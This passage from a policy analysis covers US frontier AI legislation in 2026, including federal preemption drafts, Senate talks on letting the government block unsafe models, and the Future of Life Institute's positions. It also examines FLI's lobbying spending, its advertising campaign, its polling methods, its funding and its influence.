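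Many of the groups that had fought the moratorium opposed the draft. Brad Carson, ARI's president, complained that it turned the floor for state laws into a ceiling, and his group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) publicized another letter, whose signers argued that the few state laws were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". This is largely true of the frontier laws, since New York had copied California's definitions. The organization's spokesman made a weaker argument when he cited pornographic deepfakes and chatbots that flirt with children, because states mostly deal with these by regulating how people use and deploy AI, which the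 draft expressly left to them.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), whose lawyers had found the flaws in the Blackburn-Cruz deal, viewed the draft more favorably, calling it a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill. LawAI cited a recent dispute in which the government had improvised a response to an AI company, using powers not designed for frontier models and without giving the company due process. It wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible. Groups that had agreed about the moratorium were now divided over what they would accept in exchange for preemption.

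It is unclear whether FLI took a formal position on the draft. Demand Progress named only a handful of the more than 130 signers of its letter, and FLI was not among the names it gave. FLI had reason to like the draft's audits and attention to loss of control, but also to dislike that it would let companies design their own safety frameworks.

The White House was another obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Two days before the draft came out, Roll Call reported on a new executive order under which federal agencies would review frontier models only on a voluntary basis.

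### A power to block models

By September, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a much stronger measure in their talks on catastrophic risks. They had published no text, but aides and a lobbyist described the terms to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Reuters report.

Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. State AI laws would be preempted, though the report did not make clear which ones.

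The Senate proposal would have gone further than any state frontier law then in force. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but it cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. The proposal was also close to the license FLI had wanted in 2024, except for the burden of proof. FLI's plan would have required a developer to prove its model safe before releasing it. Under the Senate terms, the government would apparently have had to decide that a model was unsafe and be ready to defend that decision in court. A company could therefore benefit from a lack of good safety tests, which under FLI's plan would have prevented it from releasing its model.

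The main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The strength of the government's power to block a release would depend partly on who ran the tests, because the government would seldom have enough evidence to block one if it had to rely on a company's own results.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators were again disagreeing over how far to go. By September 16, the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

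At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar told Semafor that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that his committee could now take it up only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). It is unclear whether the negotiators have made progress since. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires.

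Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had her own framework by early October. Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework could help both consumers and companies, but only if it replaced state laws. On this view, a federal law that lets states add their own rules just gives companies one more set of rules to follow.

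### Would FLI accept preemption in exchange for strong rules?

Kleinman's phrase "without meaningful guardrails" suggests that FLI might accept preemption with them, though it does not commit FLI to doing so. FLI's earlier statements also suggest this but do not settle it. In October 2025, Kleinman had said that states would have to keep legislating until there were strong federal standards, which makes state laws sound temporary.

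FLI gave its clearest answer on September 16, 2026, when it and 19 other organizations signed a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), to Thune, Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. The signatories asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government rather than the companies. They wanted federal law to set "a strong floor" while leaving states free to go further. They described these safeguards as the minimum they expected from a federal framework.

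Taken literally, this rules out preemption of stricter state laws even if the federal rules are excellent. Yet the signers also wrote that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards", and there they objected to the terms of the exchange. Alliances this large often produce such mixed language. The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, which work on AI safety, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. A group that mainly cares about children would gain little from a power to block models that could help make bioweapons, and might lose state laws it values. FLI could be more flexible on its own than in this letter.

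Neither proposal meets all of the letter's conditions:

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Letter FLI signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides state AI laws, scope unpublished | States may set stricter rules |
| Main federal duty | Publish a safety framework | Take care to prevent catastrophic risks | Meet standards set by the government |
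| Blocking a release | Not among the reported terms | Yes, subject to court review | Not requested explicitly |
| Testing | Audits | Still disputed | Mandatory independent audits |

The third row, the measure closest to FLI's old licensing plan, is surprising because the senators were considering more than the letter explicitly requested. However, binding standards might well include a power to stop a release.

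If FLI cared only about frontier models, the Senate's terms would be attractive. The state laws it would give up mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents after people get hurt. In return, it would get something that no state had managed to enact. Many Republicans also want preemption in a deal. Because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, Jung argued that overriding state laws would require a bipartisan compromise. By insisting on a federal floor, FLI and its allies may leave the country with state laws but no federal law.

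The best argument for insisting anyway is that the administration holding the power to block models might not use it. It had opposed even Utah's modest transparency bill. If federal officials approved every model, states that had lost their authority could do nothing about it. This argument seems strong for the next few years, though it would apply less to an independent agency with firm legal duties.

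Tegmark's preferred comparison, an "FDA for AI", does not support a simple federal floor, meaning minimum rules that states could exceed. In 2014 a federal court stopped Massachusetts from banning an opioid painkiller that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. If states could freely ban approved drugs, the agency's approval would mean much less. An AI agency with similar powers would presumably face the same problem if California could ban a model it had licensed.

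Federal car-safety law offers a possible compromise. States can set their own standard for an aspect of a car's performance only if no federal standard covers it, and following the federal rules doesn't protect a manufacturer from every lawsuit. A similar AI law would stop states from regulating an issue only after the federal government had written a rule on it, which would give companies that want uniform rules a reason to support federal ones. In 2023, FLI pointed to the agency that runs this system as a model for AI licensing, but it is unclear whether FLI would accept the same arrangement for preemption.

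## Spending, polls and evidence of influence

Some of the best-funded lobbies in Washington were active during the Senate negotiations of 2026. FLI accounted for a tiny share of federal lobbying spending, though in 2026 it announced an advertising campaign with a budget much larger than its lobbying spending.

### What FLI paid its lobbyists

FLI has used at least three outside teams in Washington. The earliest included Tony Samp. The bills in that team's filings run from the spending act for 2021 to a Senate spending bill for 2024, so it probably worked for FLI from about the end of 2020 until at least the summer of 2023. According to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, FLI lobbied for more federal money for AI safety research and for a stronger version of the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk. This fits the team's filings, which mostly list science budgets. Bloomberg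 Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 Samp headed the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, whose clients included OpenAI.

The second team came from the law firm Dentons, which registered to do "advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues". ProPublica lists no bills for this engagement, so the filings do not show whether Dentons worked on the moratorium, the defense bill or something else.

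Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying disclosures, puts FLI's payments to Dentons at about $450,000 through March 2026. It lists five quarterly reports, apparently covering all of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If the payments were equal, FLI paid $90,000 a quarter, or $360,000 in 2025, which matches the figure in secondary sources. That figure is probably right, but the site gives no quarterly breakdown. ProPublica's list begins with reports for a third, fourth and first quarter, which suggests that Dentons started work in 2024 or earlier. If the $450,000 includes payments from that period, FLI paid Dentons less than $360,000 in 2025.

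It is unclear how much FLI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* mistakenly gives a figure of $446,619. The evidence it cites is FLI's statement that it spent €446,619 on advocacy in the European Union that year, including staff salaries.

In February 2026 FLI also became a federal lobbying client of BG Advocacy, a Los Angeles firm. The fee is not known. FLI's spending on lobbying in California and New York is also unclear, since federal filings do not cover state legislatures.

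The companies on the other side spent much more:

| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Unclear | Unclear | About $360,000 |
| OpenAI | About $250,000 | $1.76 million | $2.99 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 | $1.8 million | $2.74 million through September |
| Meta | About $19 million | About $24 million | $26.29 million |

The 2025 totals for OpenAI and Meta come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and OpenAI's 2024 total comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists only in November 2023. The American Bazaar gives the two earlier figures for Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's 2025 figure is the sum of three quarters reported in Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

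Meta spent as much on lobbying every five days as FLI paid Dentons in a year. But Meta also lobbied on privacy, encryption and children's online safety, and Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied on cryptocurrency, while FLI's filings concern only AI. OpenAI is a fairer comparison, and it spent about eight times as much as FLI.

Companies also had far more lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hiring of AI lobbyists in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz alone had 42 lobbyists working on AI. Unions, universities and advocacy groups, many of which disagree with FLI, accounted for the other 18 percent of the hiring.

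These totals leave out much of what both technology companies and FLI spend on influence. In a Time article reposted by Espiritdescali, FLI's Hamza Chaudhry argued that lobbying counts only as conversations with congressional staff about specific laws, so the figures understate the companies' spending. The federal definition is somewhat broader than that, but he was right that the figures are too low. In 2024 FLI paid its two policy directors about $369,000 in salary, slightly more than it seems to have paid Dentons the following year, and little of that would appear in a lobbying report.

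At least one of FLI's allies also outspent it. A U.S. Senate (2024) record shows spending of $230,000 in one quarter of 2024, apparently by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). That is more than twice FLI's likely quarterly payment to Dentons.

### An $8 million campaign about hands

FLI started its largest known American advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, on February 9, 2026. It said it could spend up to $8 million, beginning with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of five states. The maximum is about 22 times FLI's likely payments to Dentons in 2025. How much FLI has spent is unclear.

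The advertisements were about work and family. Hardin quoted the script, which praises "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and says that machines feel no pride in their labor and cannot give a child a sense of morality. The announcement listed lost jobs, the influence of chatbots on children, and threats to privacy and health care. It did not mention extinction or superintelligence, the risks FLI had put first in 2023. Aguirre said the campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human".

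FLI wanted to show voters "how policymakers are at odds with their constituents" on AI. The advertisements in the announcement named no bill, so they probably fell outside the definition of lobbying. That would have let FLI spend on them without using much of its $1 million allowance. The advertisements also did not specify whether voters should ask for a license, an audit or a ban.

FLI presented the campaign as an answer to the political committees that the AI industry had set up for the midterm elections. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the largest, Leading the Future, had raised more than $140 million together with its affiliates by April. This is more than 17 times FLI's maximum. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the network had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races. As a 501(c)(3) charity,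 FLI could not support candidates. Other groups that favored AI safety rules could, but Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that they were far behind the industry in fundraising.

### What the polls asked

FLI and its allies countered the industry's spending with polls. In polls on SB 1047, support depended heavily on how the question was worded. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, polled Californians three times in the summer of 2024 and found that support rose from 59 to 70 percent. In the last of these polls, it described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. It had told respondents that small startups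 might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to carry out the orders of state bureaucrats.

The Chamber's description was much worse, because a small startup could have faced those fines only if it had spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a very large model. The institute described the bill's main duties fairly but left out any argument against them, such as the effect on open models. Few people in either poll would have known much about SB 1047 beforehand, so the results mostly measure reactions to a short summary.

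FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025 and published the results with its Statement on Superintelligence that October. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who might welcome the technology once it was proven safe and people who never want it developed.

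In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online, first asking them to choose between two visions (*New Poll*, 2026). In one, AI serves people instead of replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harm. In the other, progress moves fast, heavy rules are avoided, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 percent to 10, and Trump voters preferred it by 73 to 14.

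The first vision contains half a dozen popular goals, and respondents who liked only some of them could not say so. Someone who wanted strong child protection but light rules for research had to reject one or the other. Neither option mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical progress or higher prices. The result shows that voters prefer a protective approach in general, but not that 80 percent support any particular law.

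Other questions presented a single statement to agree or disagree with. For instance, 69 percent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably, and 9 percent disagreed. A known weakness of this format is that people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. The Pew Research Center once found that 55 percent of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace. When Pew offered diplomacy as the alternative, 33 percent chose military strength.

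FLI's own results hint at the problem. It found that 77 percent agreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children through AI that creates emotional attachment. Hardly anyone favors exploiting children, so many of the other 23 percent were probably undecided or not paying attention. Support for prohibiting superintelligence, a much more disputed idea, was only eight points lower. Voters may feel that strongly about superintelligence, but some may just have been agreeing with statements that sounded responsible.

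FLI weighted the sample to match the 2024 electorate and gave less weight to people who did badly on attention checks, including questions about politicians who do not exist. Weighting makes a survey less precise. The reported margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size (1,004 people), so the survey was about as precise as a random sample of 435. That hardly matters with leads of 60 or 70 points, and question wording is a much bigger source of doubt than sample size.

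Pollsters without FLI's interest in the answer have found similar public attitudes. Issue One cites a finding that roughly 80 percent of Americans support rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow development. The figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey, in which 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup got almost the same split as FLI, even though it stated the drawback of each choice and its partner in the survey was a think tank mainly concerned with technological competition with China.

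Pew reported in 2025 that 58 percent of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. That is a majority, but the ratio is nearly three to one, far below eight to one. Half of Americans told Pew that year that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

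FLI is therefore right that most Americans want more regulation of AI. Its loaded questions probably did not create that majority, though they may well have made it look larger and more united. The evidence of public support for a ban on superintelligence is weaker, because none of these Gallup and Pew questions asked about a prohibition. None of the polls shows whether people care enough about the issue to vote on it.

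### Who pays, and who benefits?

Critics of the AI-risk lobby say that it speaks for a few rich technology donors. They are right about FLI's funding, since Buterin's gift made up about 99 percent of its contributions in 2021. FLI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, also show that it lost about $214 million on asset sales over two years and spent $379 million in 2022. By the end of 2023 its net assets had fallen to $1.2 million.

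FLI replies that the gift came without conditions and that it takes no money from AI companies, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. But after 2022, FLI itself no longer held most of the money and needed new contributions to keep operating. Its tax filing for 2024 reports $21.1 million in contributions, while its annual report lists only about $85,000 in income. The annual report may have left out transfers from related organizations, which supplied nearly all of FLI's revenue in 2025. Finding out who pays for FLI's advocacy therefore requires reading several sets of accounts.

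The rule against company money also does not cover people who own stakes in companies. Elon Musk, who gave FLI its first large donation, registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the publication of the pause letter, which he signed. Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board and helps set its positions, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Both men had a financial interest in which rules Congress adopted.

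That does not show that FLI works for xAI or Anthropic. Its proposed ban on superintelligence would hurt both as much as any other AI company, and in 2024 it wanted stronger federal rules than Anthropic would accept from California. FLI's opponents also have few donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

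These donations are also some evidence against the charge that licensing would mainly protect the largest companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it thinks would stifle innovation. He would be unlikely to oppose such rules if they greatly benefited OpenAI. Still, whatever FLI intends, a company can dislike a regulation and later gain from it if smaller rivals find it harder to follow.

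Other critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors wrote that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. The criticism that it focused on hypothetical risks was largely fair, though the letter also mentioned propaganda and job losses.

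The evidence is mostly against the claim about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed news about different AI risks to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. They reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Their study was of ordinary readers, though, and a committee chair who can hold only three hearings on AI in a year has to choose which risks to cover.

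FLI has responded to this criticism mostly by changing the issues it talks about. Its partnership with Florida and its 2026 campaign were about chatbots, children and jobs. The voter survey tested support for principles from a declaration whose signers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Labor unions and parents' groups chose to sign alongside FLI and are well placed to judge whether it is taking attention away from them, even if a skeptic could say FLI took up these issues because they poll better than extinction.

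Tegmark, by contrast, thinks the industry has the advantage. He told ABC News, in *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, that for academics, trying to offset industry lobbying was like attempting a conversation in "the front row of a heavy metal concert". ABC introduced him as an MIT professor, but he also led the Future of Life Institute, a charity with its own lobbyists, so the comparison applies less to him than to most of his university colleagues.

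### Did FLI change anything?

To check an advocate's influence on a bill, one can ask whether the advocate's wording got into the text, whether lawmakers or reporters credit the advocate, and whether the result would have been different without the advocate. The last question matters most and is the hardest to answer.

| | FLI's wording in the text | Credit from others | Different result without FLI |
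|---|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, 2024 | None that is clearly FLI's | None known | Probably not |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Possibly the audit requirement | Legislative staff quoted FLI | Perhaps the audits, but not the veto |
| SB 53, 2025 | None known | Listed among more than 50 supporters | Probably not |
| Moratorium vote, 2025 | None known | Mentioned as a lobbying group, not as decisive | Probably not |

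The roadmap is the weakest evidence of FLI's influence. Tegmark attended one of the nine forums, but access was not rare, and many people who opposed his aims attended too. A lobbyist for the Center for Humane Technology, another critic of the industry, told Bloomberg Government that he had shared a room with Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates during the same discussions. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Todd Young, one of the four hosts, told Politico that the more people learned about some AI models, the more comfortable they were with the government's existing steps. His remark suggests that FLI had not persuaded him. The roadmap's questions about liability and testing match some of FLI's requests, but it omits licensing, FLI's main request.

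SB 1047 is the only one of the four with written evidence of a link to FLI. Legislative staff quoted FLI's letter when they suggested the audits that the bill later required. This makes some influence plausible, though the staff might have suggested audits anyway. The requirement never became law because the governor vetoed the bill, and Wiener later cut a similar provision from SB 53.

FLI could claim some indirect credit for SB 53. The fight over SB 1047 led Newsom to convene his experts, and their report shaped the later bill, so everyone who drew attention to SB 1047 contributed something to SB 53. FLI was one of many contributors, who also included SB 1047's three official sponsors, state senator Scott Wiener and several famous scientists. Anthropic's support probably mattered more in 2025, because it let Wiener show that a company he wanted to regulate could accept the law.

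Spending was a poor predictor of who got credit for the moratorium's defeat. A U.S. Senate (2025) record, apparently from Encode, reports $50,000 of lobbying in the quarter when most of the fight took place. FLI was probably paying Dentons $90,000 a quarter at the time. Yet the publication Transformer named Encode, but not FLI, among the groups that may have helped change Marsha Blackburn's mind. Bloomberg Government attributes the removal only to objections from Senate Republicans. Andreessen Horowitz, which favored the moratorium, spent $790,000 that quarter on all its issues, and the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

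FLI backed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and there is no clear sign that it worked on New York's, but the two states ended up with almost the same rules. This suggests that FLI's support made little difference to the final text in California. The comparison is rough, because Hochul copied much of her version from SB 53 and would have had no California law to copy if the bill had failed.

All three tests favor groups that draft clauses and count votes. FLI's strongest claim to influence is that it changed which questions lawmakers ask, and the tests would largely miss that. Mike Rounds raised the pause letter at a Senate hearing within a month of its publication, and staff in both houses of California's legislature were quoting it a year later. But ChatGPT was already spreading quickly when FLI published the letter, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a separate warning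 about extinction that May. Without FLI, Congress would almost certainly still have held hearings on AI in 2023, but it might have spent less time in them on whether people could lose control of the technology.
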